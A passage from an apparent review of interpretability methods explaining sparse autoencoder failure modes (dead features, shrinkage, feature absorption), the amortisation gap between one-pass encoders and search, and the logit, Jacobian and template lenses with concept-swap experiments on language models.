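| GPT-2 | 32 | 15–18% | 15–18% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 35–127 | 12–29% | 13–39% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20–62 | 5–26% | 11–36% |
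| Llama 3.1 8B | 29–35 | 32–42% | 32–44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 or 100 | 21–33% | 21–34% |

The two scores are close for GPT-2 and Qwen3 partly because of how the developers treated extreme activations. OpenAI rescaled each GPT-2 activation before encoding it, and the Qwen team left very large activations out of training. The Qwen3 figures also exclude these activations, which are about 0.8% of the total. When they are included, some of the Qwen3 dictionaries give less accurate reconstructions than using the average activation every time.

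Sparse codes still describe activations better than PCA does. With 64 coefficients each, Delisle and Tan's own autoencoders beat PCA, even when PCA could choose a different 64 components for every activation. The autoencoders left 12–33% of the variance outside the first direction unexplained. Removing that direction before encoding and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by a third in Qwen 2.5 7B, but by less than 5% in the other models.

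A reconstruction can also explain most of the variance and still lose information the model uses. A more direct test replaces the activations with their reconstructions and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied both measures to Qwen3 1.7B in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 had little effect on the variance explained, but it generally improved the predictions. A larger dictionary wasn't always better. For the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, a dictionary of 65,000 directions preserved the predictions less consistently than one of 16,000.

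### Dead features

Some features in a dictionary may be dead, meaning that their coefficients are zero on all or nearly all inputs, for example on more than 99.99% of them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, dead features can make up 10–50% of the dictionary in a poorly tuned autoencoder. They rarely recover without help. When the ReLU outputs zero, the decoder multiplies the feature's direction by zero, so small changes to that direction or to the feature's encoder weights don't affect the loss, and training gets no gradient for updating them.

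One cause of dead features is a sparsity penalty that is too strong at the start, which switches features off before they have learned anything useful. Another is the data. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins. A feature's reading before the ReLU is the sum of two parts, a constant that comes from the average activation and a part that varies with the input. Very large entries in the average activation can make the constant dominate. If the constant is −10 and the varying part never exceeds 3, the reading is always negative and the feature is dead before training begins.

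Bricken and colleagues resampled dead features. At intervals, they found the features that had stopped activating and reset their encoder weights to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. A common alternative is an auxiliary loss that trains the dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. *Qwen-Scope* used one, and almost all its autoencoders had a negligible number of dead features. But an auxiliary loss doesn't always work. On the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), many features still fired extremely rarely when the autoencoder could use only about 15 at a time, which suggests that training had settled into a poor solution.

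Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Foundation of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain how such solutions arise. Suppose the network has two features, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only one is present at a time. The autoencoder has two units, and only the one with the larger reading may switch on. If unit 1 has the larger reading for both features, unit 2 is dead. Unit 1 must then reconstruct both features with a single direction, and the best it can do is a compromise. If its probe and direction are both (0.71, 0.71), for example, it reconstructs each feature as (0.5, 0.5).

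The two squared errors add up to 1, but both would be zero if each feature had its own unit. No small change to the weights reduces the error, because unit 1 still wins for both features. Gradient descent makes only small changes, so it gets stuck. Resampling works because it makes a large change, moving unit 2 straight to an input that unit 1 reconstructs badly.

Tang and colleagues prove that bad solutions of this kind exist for any number of features, and that good solutions with very little error exist too. Their analysis assumes that activations are sums of nearly perpendicular feature directions, and it mostly covers inputs with a single active feature. It doesn't predict how often training will end in a bad solution.

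### Coefficients that are too small

The L1 penalty makes every coefficient too small, as it does in the lasso. The usual fix is to choose which features are active separately from estimating their strengths, for example by keeping the k largest readings without penalising their size. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this hard cut-off makes dead features more common, so these designs depend heavily on auxiliary losses.

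Coefficients can also shrink without any penalty. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an example in which two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0, while a third feature that has a dimension to itself keeps its full strength. We would expect this if the first two have opposite directions, like the pairs in the toy networks, and partly cancel to leave 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2. A better encoder wouldn't help, because the activation is the same as if the first feature had been active alone at 0.2.

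### Specific features that absorb general ones

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes two ways a dictionary can fail to capture a general feature fully. In feature splitting, a feature for punctuation splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation as a whole. In feature absorption, the general feature remains but stops responding to some of the cases it should cover. For example, a feature for numbers may stop responding to dates and percentages once the dictionary contains separate features for those.

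Training encourages absorption because it can lower the L1 penalty without making the reconstruction worse. Let the network's direction for numbers be (1, 0) and its direction for dates be (0, 1). A date is also a number, so its activation is (1, 1). The faithful code uses both directions at strength 1, so its L1 norm is 2. If the autoencoder changes its date direction to (0.71, 0.71), it can reconstruct the same activation with that direction alone at strength 1.41, which reduces the L1 norm to 1.41. The number feature then no longer activates when a date appears.

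Tang and colleagues use "absorption" more broadly, for any unit that responds to several features, and treat it as a failure to find the best solution. In the example of numbers and dates, however, the wrong solution has the lower loss, so training the same autoencoder better would not restore the missing feature. A researcher who used the number feature to find every number in a text would miss the dates.

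## What an encoder can find in one pass

A sparse autoencoder's encoder finds each code in one pass, which takes much less computation than a separate search for each code but may give a worse result. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes the encoder as amortising the search, and researchers call the loss of code quality the amortisation gap.

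### Encoders as projections

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the nonlinear function in each of the usual encoders moves the readings (the inner products with the probes, plus biases) to the nearest point in a set of allowed codes, or is built from steps that do.

| Encoder | Allowed codes | What the readings (2.6, 0.4, −0.5) become |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All coefficients zero or more | (2.6, 0.4, 0) |
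| TopK, with k = 1 | Zero or more, and at most k nonzero | (2.6, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, with a threshold of 0.5 | Each coefficient either zero or above the threshold | (2.6, 0, 0) |

JumpReLU combines two projections, a ReLU and an on/off step. It subtracts the threshold from each coefficient and applies the ReLU, then adds the threshold back to every coefficient that is still positive. The on/off step, which is a projection onto codes made of zeros and ones, selects those coefficients.

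These encoders look for the allowed code nearest to the readings, whereas sparse coding looks for the allowed code whose reconstruction is nearest to the activation. The two codes are the same if the directions form an orthonormal basis and also serve as the probes, but they can differ greatly if the directions overlap. For example, suppose x = (2.2, 1.6) and the directions are d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), again used as the probes. The readings are 2.2, 1.6 and 2.6, and the ReLU leaves them unchanged because they are nonnegative. The reconstruction is (3.76, 3.68), which is nearly twice as long as x. Training can find better probes and biases, but it has to use the same ones for every input.

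### What each encoder assumes about the data

For each encoder, Hindupur and colleagues work out a feature's receptive field, which is the region of activations that switch the feature on. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can match a concept exactly only if such a boundary separates the concept's activations from all the others.

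With TopK, a feature is on when its reading is among the k largest. If there are no biases, doubling an activation doubles every reading but doesn't change which k are largest, so concepts must differ in direction to turn on different features. TopK also uses the same number of features for every input, which suits concepts that all vary along the same number of dimensions.

To test these predictions, the researchers trained autoencoders on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In a two-dimensional dataset, a straight line could cut off the clusters far from the origin but not the ones close to it. They scored features by F1, which is 1 when a feature is active on every point of a cluster and on no other points. The best ReLU and JumpReLU features scored 1 on a far cluster, but none scored above 0.5 on a near one. TopK did somewhat poorly on both. In another dataset,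 the clusters varied along 6 to 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU used more features for clusters with more dimensions.

The researchers then designed SpaDE, an encoder without these particular weaknesses. It measures the distance from the activation to a set of learned prototypes and makes the features compete by requiring nonnegative coefficients that add up to 1. SpaDE scored 1 on both kinds of cluster. In small transformers trained on an artificial grammar, it had features that matched each part of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. SpaDE's best features also matched the classes more closely than the other encoders' did when the vision model DINOv2 processed images from ten classes. A few classes, such as French horns and petrol pumps, had a perfect match.

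SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, and Hindupur and colleagues don't present it as the best encoder for every purpose. They also studied mutually exclusive concepts. Their experiments show how well an encoder can tell clusters apart, which is a different task from splitting a sum into its parts.

### A direction between two others

One-pass encoders also have trouble with sums when directions overlap. Suppose the network formed x = (2.2, 1.6) from 1·d1 + 2·d3, and the encoder uses d2 as the probe for feature 2. The reading is 1.6, although feature 2 is absent. The activation (0, 1.6), which contains only feature 2, at strength 1.6, gives the same reading, so no bias or threshold can separate the two cases.

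The probe (−4/3, 1) removes this error. It is perpendicular to d3, and its inner product with d2 is 1. For x it gives −2.93 + 1.6 = −1.33, which the ReLU turns into zero, and for (0, 1.6) it still gives 1.6. But the probe also subtracts 4/3 for every unit of feature 1. If features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, the result is −1/3, which the ReLU also turns into zero, so the encoder misses feature 2.

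Feature 3 has no good probe, even if only one feature is ever active. To stay off for features 1 and 2, its probe must have an inner product of zero or less with both d1 and d2. But d3 = 0.6·d1 + 0.8·d2, so the probe's inner product with d3 is then also zero or less. Adding a bias only changes how strong feature 1 or 2 must be to turn the probe on by mistake. A search by matching pursuit still works, because its first pick is always right. A TopK encoder with k = 1 and the directions as probes also works, because it keeps only the largest reading. For 2·d3, the readings are 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, so it keeps feature 3.

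### Why no set of weights is enough

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that no linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every code if there are more features than dimensions, two or more features can be active together, and there are still enough dimensions for a search to recover every code.

The proof compares activations containing one feature with activations containing two:

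1. When only feature j is active, the reading for feature i must be zero or negative, so that the ReLU removes it.
2. When i and j are both active, the reading for i is the sum of what each would produce alone, and it must equal the strength of i. The contribution from j must therefore be exactly zero.
3. The same holds for every pair, so each probe must be perpendicular to every direction except its own. This is perfect linear reading, which is impossible with more features than dimensions.

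The ReLU makes negative interference harmless only while the feature is absent. When the feature is present, the same interference lowers its reading, which is why the encoder direction (−4/3, 1) missed feature 2. (In two dimensions a search might miss it too, because d1 + d2 equals 0.25·d1 + 1.25·d3. The theorem applies to dictionaries with enough dimensions to rule this out.) Step 2 also applies to TopK and JumpReLU, which leave the surviving readings unchanged. They may pick the right features but can't get every strength right.

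The theorem is about exact recovery of every possible code, and it doesn't specify how large the errors must be. O'Neill and colleagues contrast it with earlier proofs that a ReLU encoder usually finds the right features if the codes are random and its weights start close to the true dictionary. The theorem is also compatible with the bounds of Garg and colleagues, which show that fixed probes can read all sparse codes to within a tolerance when there are enough dimensions.

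*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for noisy activations whose features are either on or off. If a feature's direction overlaps with another that isn't parallel to it, no function of a single inner product gives the exact probability that the feature is present. This is true even when there are no more features than dimensions, as with two features in two dimensions.

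The paper's example is a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof suggests rain, and since rain would also explain the lawn, the sprinkler becomes less likely. Statisticians call this explaining away. A fixed probe can imitate it by subtracting some fraction of the roof's wetness from the lawn's. But once the roof is wet enough to make rain certain, a wetter roof should make no difference, and the fixed probe keeps subtracting more. The result covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not TopK encoders, where one feature's reading can displace another's.

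### Accuracy against compute

O'Neill and colleagues measured the gap on artificial data with 16 features, three active at a time, in 8 dimensions. They compared a standard one-layer encoder with encoders that have an extra hidden layer, and with sparse coding, which searches for each code by gradient descent. They defined accuracy as the average correlation between the true and recovered coefficients.

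With the correct codes as training targets, the widest two-layer encoder scored about 0.1 higher than the one-layer encoder. Two-layer encoders of every width needed about the same total computation to pass the one-layer encoder's best score. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding was over 10% more accurate than the other methods and used about as much computation as a two-layer encoder with 256 hidden units. Its advantage was largest where compressed sensing theory predicts that a search can recover the codes. With 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, two-layer encoders beat the one-layer encoder by slightly more than before.

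They also trained three autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 Small, each with 16,896 directions. They scored interpretability much as the 2023 study of Pythia-70M had. One copy of GPT-4o explained each feature, and a second tested the explanation on new examples. Each explanation also drew on the tokens that its feature promoted in the output.

| Encoder | Active features per token | Normalised squared error | Dead features | Median F1 of the explanations |
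|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 36 | 0.061 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| Two layers | 31 | 0.055 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Search, 100 steps | 19, ignoring tiny coefficients | 0.070 | none | about 0.6 |

The two-layer encoder had the most interpretable features and the smallest error, although it works in one pass. O'Neill and colleagues couldn't explain why it did so well. The search did no better than the one-layer encoder, and they attributed this to poor tuning.

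### Matching pursuit inside the encoder

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced MP-SAE, an autoencoder whose encoder subtracts a bias from the activation and then runs matching pursuit for a fixed number of steps. The pursuit uses the dictionary directions, so there are no separate encoder weights. Training adjusts the dictionary to shrink the final residual.

After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just picked, but not necessarily to earlier ones. With x = (2.2, 1.6), the residual is perpendicular to d3 after the first pick but not after the second. *From Flat to Hierarchical* reports that in trained MP-SAEs, the residual was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier picks. The features in the MP-SAEs' dictionaries overlapped more with one another than those in one-pass autoencoders' dictionaries, but the features chosen for any one input overlapped less.

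This property should help with hierarchies, where a specific concept appears only when a general one does. The researchers built a test with 20 known directions: 11 for general concepts, and three for specific concepts under each of three of those. Directions at different levels were perpendicular, while those for specific concepts under the same general one overlapped. ReLU autoencoders and BatchTopK autoencoders, which keep the largest readings across a batch of inputs, tilted the specific directions towards the general one, as in feature absorption. Matryoshka autoencoders, whose first few features must reconstruct the activation on their own, kept the levels separate but made the directions for specific concepts under the same general one point away from each other. MP-SAE recovered both relationships when the overlap was low or moderate. At high overlap it became less accurate on both,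 and eventually preserved only the separation between levels.

On four vision models, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than one-pass autoencoders with the same number of active features. Extra steps never increase its error, so a user can choose the number of active features after training, whereas a TopK autoencoder can get worse if k differs from its training value. On images of handwritten digits, Costa and colleagues found that MP-SAE tended to pick directions resembling whole digits first and pen strokes later. Its reconstructions also kept improving as the dictionary grew, after those of the one-pass autoencoders had levelled off.

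The researchers also trained autoencoders on CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one space. Most features of the standard autoencoders responded only to images or only to text, while many MP-SAE features responded to both. Their explanation is that the features picked early account for what is specific to images or to text, leaving a residual in which shared content stands out. But a feature that responds to both may not mean the same thing in each.

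MP-SAE's drawback is the amount of computation it needs. In *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin (2025) trained versions with about 32,000 directions on Gemma 2 2B, a language model whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Each pick takes about 75 million multiplications, so fifty picks take 3.8 billion, more than the model needs to process a token. Chanin's version stopped when the residual was small enough, when it picked the same feature repeatedly, or when it reached a maximum number of steps.

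### Better features or better reconstructions

Several experiments tested whether searching for each code makes the features more useful as well as the reconstructions more accurate. The simplest way to test this is to keep a trained dictionary and replace only its encoder. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* did this with orthogonal matching pursuit, and the reconstructions preserved more of the language model's predictive performance. For the most compressed dictionaries, the gain was 7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-3B and 12 on Llama-3.2-1B.

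Predictions can improve without the feature directions improving. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues argue that the amortisation gap is largest when features are correlated or hierarchical. When they ran a search on dictionaries from trained autoencoders, they still recovered the known features poorly, and Vafaii and colleagues conclude from this that the dictionary was the bottleneck. A search can combine the available directions more accurately but can't correct one that mixes two features.

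Vafaii and colleagues also review mixed results from Sun, Wang and Hu (2026). Additional search steps improved the reconstructions of BatchTopK autoencoders but hardly changed how well their features predicted labelled concepts. But on Pythia-160M, a small model, the extra steps made features more selective and generally made interventions on them more effective.

Using the search during training can improve the dictionary or make it worse. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin's MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better than one-pass autoencoders, but their features were worse at predicting labelled concepts. Chanin advised against them as a first choice for practical work.

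*SynthSAEBench* suggests a reason. It tests autoencoders on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, including correlated and hierarchical ones. MP-SAE explained the most variance of the autoencoders tested but was poor at recovering the features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, MP-SAE explained even more variance but recovered the features less accurately, because it was exploiting chance overlaps between directions. We estimate that in 768 dimensions, the best match among 4,096 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with a given vector, so each pick removes about 1.7% of the squared residual even if the chosen feature has nothing to do with the input.

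The best evidence for search comes from BeFOND, a method Vafaii and colleagues introduced in October 2026. It has no trained encoder. For each activation, it starts with a probability that each feature is on and updates all the probabilities together for about ten steps. During these updates, active features reduce the evidence for others that overlap with them. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary learns, by compensating for the smaller updates that rare features receive. Under ordinary gradient descent, a feature that is active a hundred times less often receives updates a hundred times smaller on average.

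The table compares dictionaries of 524,288 directions for Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well a single feature predicts a labelled concept. The intervention score is higher when altering features changes one attribute the model represents without changing the others.

| Method | Search for each input | Training tokens | Probing accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | Yes | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
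| Older variational method | Yes | 50 million | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| Matryoshka (probing) and BatchTopK (intervention) | No | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, released by Google DeepMind | No | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND leads only slightly in probing, and the gaps between methods narrow when the predictions can use five features. It leads much more clearly in intervention. The older variational method also searches for each code, but it did worse than the one-pass autoencoders, so search alone can't explain BeFOND's results. On artificial data, removing the competition between features made BeFOND's dictionaries worse, especially when features overlapped heavily. This suggests that search helps, provided the dictionary is also learned well.

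### The case for cheap encoders

*SynthSAEBench* also provides evidence that one pass is often enough. It used labels to train a separate logistic probe for each of the 4,096 most common features. Each probe takes one inner product and applies a threshold, as each unit of a one-pass encoder does. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best autoencoder. So for these features, most of the autoencoders' errors came from the weights they had learned without labels, and better weights could have removed those errors in one pass. However, the probes only had to detect whether a feature was present, and measuring its strength is harder.

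A method that encodes by search can still be quick to train. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* builds a dictionary from activations, adding one whenever matching pursuit can't reconstruct it well from those already in the dictionary. Building the dictionary takes about 1% of the time needed to train a sparse autoencoder, although encoding each new activation still requires a search. The researchers used ITDA on Llama 3.1 models with up to 405 billion parameters.

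Even if search took no compute, there would be reason to prefer a simple encoder, because its errors can match those of the network's own neurons. A neuron in the next layer takes a single inner product, so it makes the same errors as a one-pass encoder with the same probe. If its probe is d2, it responds to x = (2.2, 1.6) as though feature 2 were present at strength 1.6. We can use the one-pass reading to predict that response, even though a search that correctly finds feature 2 absent shows how the network formed the activation.

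O'Neill and colleagues think this argument restricts encoders too much, because activations are the product of many rounds of computation. Their two-layer encoder is a reasonable compromise. A transformer's feed-forward layer also consists of two linear maps with a nonlinear function in between, so the network can do the same kind of computation in one layer. Their encoder is larger, though, with 8,448 hidden units compared with 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small.

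## Decomposing an activation into words

Every language model stores a vector for each token in its vocabulary and compares its final activation with these vectors to choose the next token. Each vector is therefore already labeled with a token. If these vectors, or versions of them adapted to earlier layers, could serve as the dictionary D, we could write an activation as a sum of word vectors without training an autoencoder or working out what its features mean.

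### The logit lens

The stored vectors are the rows of the model's output matrix. After the last layer, the model rescales the residual stream vector and takes its inner product with each row. The results, called logits, determine the probability of each token. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with the vector from a middle layer and reading the tokens with the highest logits. This method, called the logit lens, shows which tokens the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing.

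*J-Space* (2026) applies it to Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". To continue correctly, the model has to identify the animal as a spider. From layer 15 to the mid-twenties, the top tokens are generic continuations such as "been" and "not". The words "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29.

*Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) explains why the logit lens works poorly in early layers. A direction in the residual stream can affect the output directly, by staying in the stream until the end, or indirectly, when a later layer reads it and writes something else. The logit lens counts only the direct effect, and an activation from an early layer still has many layers after it that can produce indirect effects.

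Suppose the output vector for "spider" is (0, 1), but a middle layer represents spiders with the direction (1, 0). A later layer adds the first entry to the second. If the middle-layer activation is (2, 0), the logit lens gives "spider" a score of 0. The later layer changes the activation to (2, 2), so the model's final score for "spider" is 2.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues proposed a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output of a function changes when we slightly change each input. In the example, the Jacobian J of the later layer has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). Swapping J's rows with its columns, then multiplying by the output vector u = (0, 1), gives Jᵀu = (1, 1). The inner product of this vector with (2, 0)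 is 2, the right score.

The later layers of a real model are nonlinear, so the Jacobian is different for every prompt. Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, average it:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. For each token position t, compute how a small change to the activation h at the chosen layer would change the final activation at t and at every later position t′.
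3. Average these Jacobians over all pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer:

 J = average of ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(layer, t), for t′ ≥ t

4. For each token, with output vector u, compute the J-lens vector v = Jᵀu.

To read an activation, we multiply it by J, then apply the model's usual rescaling and output matrix. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of the activation with that token's J-lens vector. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) describes each J-lens vector as the direction in which a small change to the activation raises the token's score most, on average across contexts.

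The averaging separates a concept from how a particular prompt uses it. When a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening the concept "spider" also raises the score of "8", so a Jacobian from that prompt alone would mix spiders into the vector for "8". Most texts that mention spiders don't count their legs, so that link should mostly vanish from the average, while the link between spiders and the word "spider" remains.

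*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the lens favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts. The average Jacobian may still contain a lot of noise. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) finds that the largest Jacobians are concentrated in a small share of position pairs, which are either close together or involve a few particular positions. It proposes discarding the other pairs to reduce the noise.

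On the Gemma prompt, the J-lens finds "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, before any spider-related word appears in the logit lens. At layer 25, the J-lens shifts to words for body parts, such as "legs" and "claws".

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses more systematically on six sets of prompts that required Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The J-lens ranked this concept higher than the logit lens did on all six sets, modestly on two and substantially on four. Both beat the tuned lens, which trains a linear map at each layer to predict the model's final output. The tuned lens often showed the answer many layers early and missed the steps leading to it. The J-lens outperformed the other two even when it was averaged over only ten prompts.

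### From a ranked list to a sparse combination

Like other top-k readings, a ranking of tokens by inner product can be redundant when directions overlap. For example, "spider", "spiders" and "Spider" can all rank near the top and push unrelated concepts down the list.

A vocabulary can hold about 250,000 tokens, far more than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors are typically overcomplete and an activation can be written as a combination of them in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only k vectors in each combination, with k usually at most 25, and require nonnegative coefficients. They call the set of all such combinations the J-space.

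Adding two points in the J-space can give a point outside it, so the J-space is not a vector space. If the J-lens vectors were our dictionary's d1 = (1, 0), d2 = (0, 1) and d3 = (0.6, 0.8), and k were 1, the J-space would be three rays starting at the origin. The point on these rays nearest to x = (2.2, 1.6) is 2.6·d3 = (1.56, 2.08). This is the J-space part of x, and the remainder is (0.64, −0.48).

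Gurnee and colleagues use gradient pursuit to approximate the nearest point. Similar tokens compete for inclusion, so the resulting list is usually less redundant than the top of the ranking.

The ranking gives the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, while the decomposition gives a few vectors that together approximate the activation. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses both to interpret directions in a model. Its ranking also includes the lowest-scoring tokens, which a decomposition with nonnegative coefficients can't show.

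### Swapping one concept for another

A readable list of words doesn't prove that the model uses the corresponding vectors. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts inside the model. They took the J-lens vectors of two tokens, used least squares to find the coefficient of each in the activation, and swapped the coefficients. They left the part of the activation perpendicular to both vectors unchanged. Swapping the coefficients in 1·d1 + 2·d3 gives 2·d1 + 1·d3, or (2.6, 0.8).

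When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8". After researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", it answered "6".

Another experiment tested whether the J-space part of a concept matters more than the rest. To get a vector for each concept, the researchers recorded the activation just before Claude responded to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They used gradient pursuit with k = 16 to split each vector into a J-space part and a remainder. Across concepts and layers, the J-space part held a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance (its squared length).

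They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for an item outside its ten most likely answers. They made the swap along the J-lens vectors, the J-space parts of the concept vectors, or the remainders, and scaled every change to the same size. A trial counted as a success if the new item became one of Claude's five most likely answers.

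They ran a similar test on two-step questions like the one about spiders. They built vectors for the unspoken concept from the average activations of prompts that implied it. In this test, a trial succeeded only if the new answer came first.

| | Naming an item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors allowed, k | 16 | 25 |
| Share of the concept vector in the J-space | 6–7% | 10–15% |
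| Success when swapping J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping J-space parts | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping remainders, with J-space coefficients held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder had its modest effect mostly because later layers used it to reconstruct the concept in the J-space.

Some of the 88% follows from how J-lens vectors are defined. A J-lens vector is the direction that raises a token's score most for a change of a given size, so we should expect it to be good at making the model name that token. The two-step questions are a better test because the swapped concept is not the answer. However, the vector for "France" might contain some of the vector for "Paris", so that swapping countries also swaps capitals. Gurnee and colleagues checked for this by swapping the answers directly. Swapping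 the unspoken concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, as we would expect if the model works out the country before the capital.

The 6–7% is not evidence on its own that concepts are made of words. Even if the J-lens vectors pointed in random directions, the best sixteen out of 250,000 would capture roughly 7% of a vector in 4,000 dimensions, or 3.5% in 8,000. The swaps are much better evidence, because an arbitrary 6% of the vector would be unlikely to have more effect than the other 94%.

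The small share also makes sense if J-lens vectors are closer to probe vectors than to feature directions. They are derived from what later layers respond to, whereas an average of activations shows what earlier layers wrote. A share of 6.5% means that the concept vector and its J-space part are about 75 degrees apart. Garg and colleagues showed that a feature's direction can be nearly perpendicular to the probe that reads it, so later layers could read a concept accurately even at 75 degrees. But if J-lens vectors do resemble probe vectors, a sum of them wouldn't show how the network built the activation.

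### How much of an activation the words explain

Gurnee and colleagues also decomposed whole activations. The J-space part explained at most 10 percentage points more of the variance than a control set of random directions did at every layer they measured.

A combination of 25 tokens leaves most of an activation's variance unexplained, so an activation can't be reduced to a short list of words. A larger combination of tokens can reproduce it, but so can a combination from any overcomplete dictionary. When the researchers compared the J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder, only a small fraction of the features pointed along it. The rest were mostly about syntax and other low-level properties of the text.

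The model can also use a concept without relying on its J-lens vector. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore also represent the language in a form that the swap didn't change.

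The amount of variance a direction explains doesn't measure its importance. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* proves that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance. The J-space could also look smaller than it is if extreme activations dominate Claude's variance, as Delisle and Tan found in many other models. Unless the researchers corrected for this, the J-space could explain a much larger share of the variance once those activations are excluded.

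The share also depends on k, the limit on the number of J-lens vectors, which Gurnee and colleagues call somewhat arbitrary. They chose 25 because, for a typical activation in the middle and later layers, adding another J-lens vector after around 25 improves the reconstruction less than adding a random direction does. This cutoff varies with the context and is near zero in the first third of the network.

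Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After Claude read "shark" at the start of a list, the J-lens also ranked "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean" highly. When the list contained 80 words from one category, nearly all of them appeared among the highly ranked words by the time Claude had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any point across all the middle and later layers combined, and only one or two appeared in a single layer. The researchers' explanation is that the model represents the category, which the lens can express only as a collection of its members.

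Gurnee and colleagues liken the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of human consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, two of that theory's developers, largely accept the comparison in a commentary written with colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, but they stress that Claude lacks a body and lasting memories of events.

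### Concepts without a token

The J-lens has a vector for each token and no others. If a model splits "blackmail" into two tokens, the lens can show only "black". If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, the lens has no vector for twenty-two. A sparse autoencoder can learn a direction for a concept that takes several tokens to write, but someone then has to work out what the direction means.

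The concepts the lens can show therefore depend on how the developers divided text into tokens. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026) gives an example from Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes whole Chinese phrases. On ambiguous English sentences, such as crossword clues and lines of poetry, the J-lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean". Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognise puns and rhymes, though Nanda calls the results preliminary and notes that steering might simply have damaged the model. An English model might represent the same concept, but the J-lens couldn't show it without a token for it.

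Gurnee and colleagues tried to fill the gap with what they call a template lens, which covers about 12,700 common words:

1. Write short passages that lead up to the word without using it.
2. Average the model's activations at the point where the word would come next.
3. Subtract the average for the other words.
4. Multiply by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, which turns the difference into a probe vector.

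The J-lens got much worse at finding unspoken concepts as their length increased from one token to four, while the template lens performed about equally well at every length. Swapping the Tchaikovsky and Beethoven templates changed the nationality Claude gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, but swapping the vectors for the first token of each name did not. However, like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes shows the answer instead of the steps that lead to it. A few words also appear in its readings of seemingly unrelated texts.

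### Tests on other models

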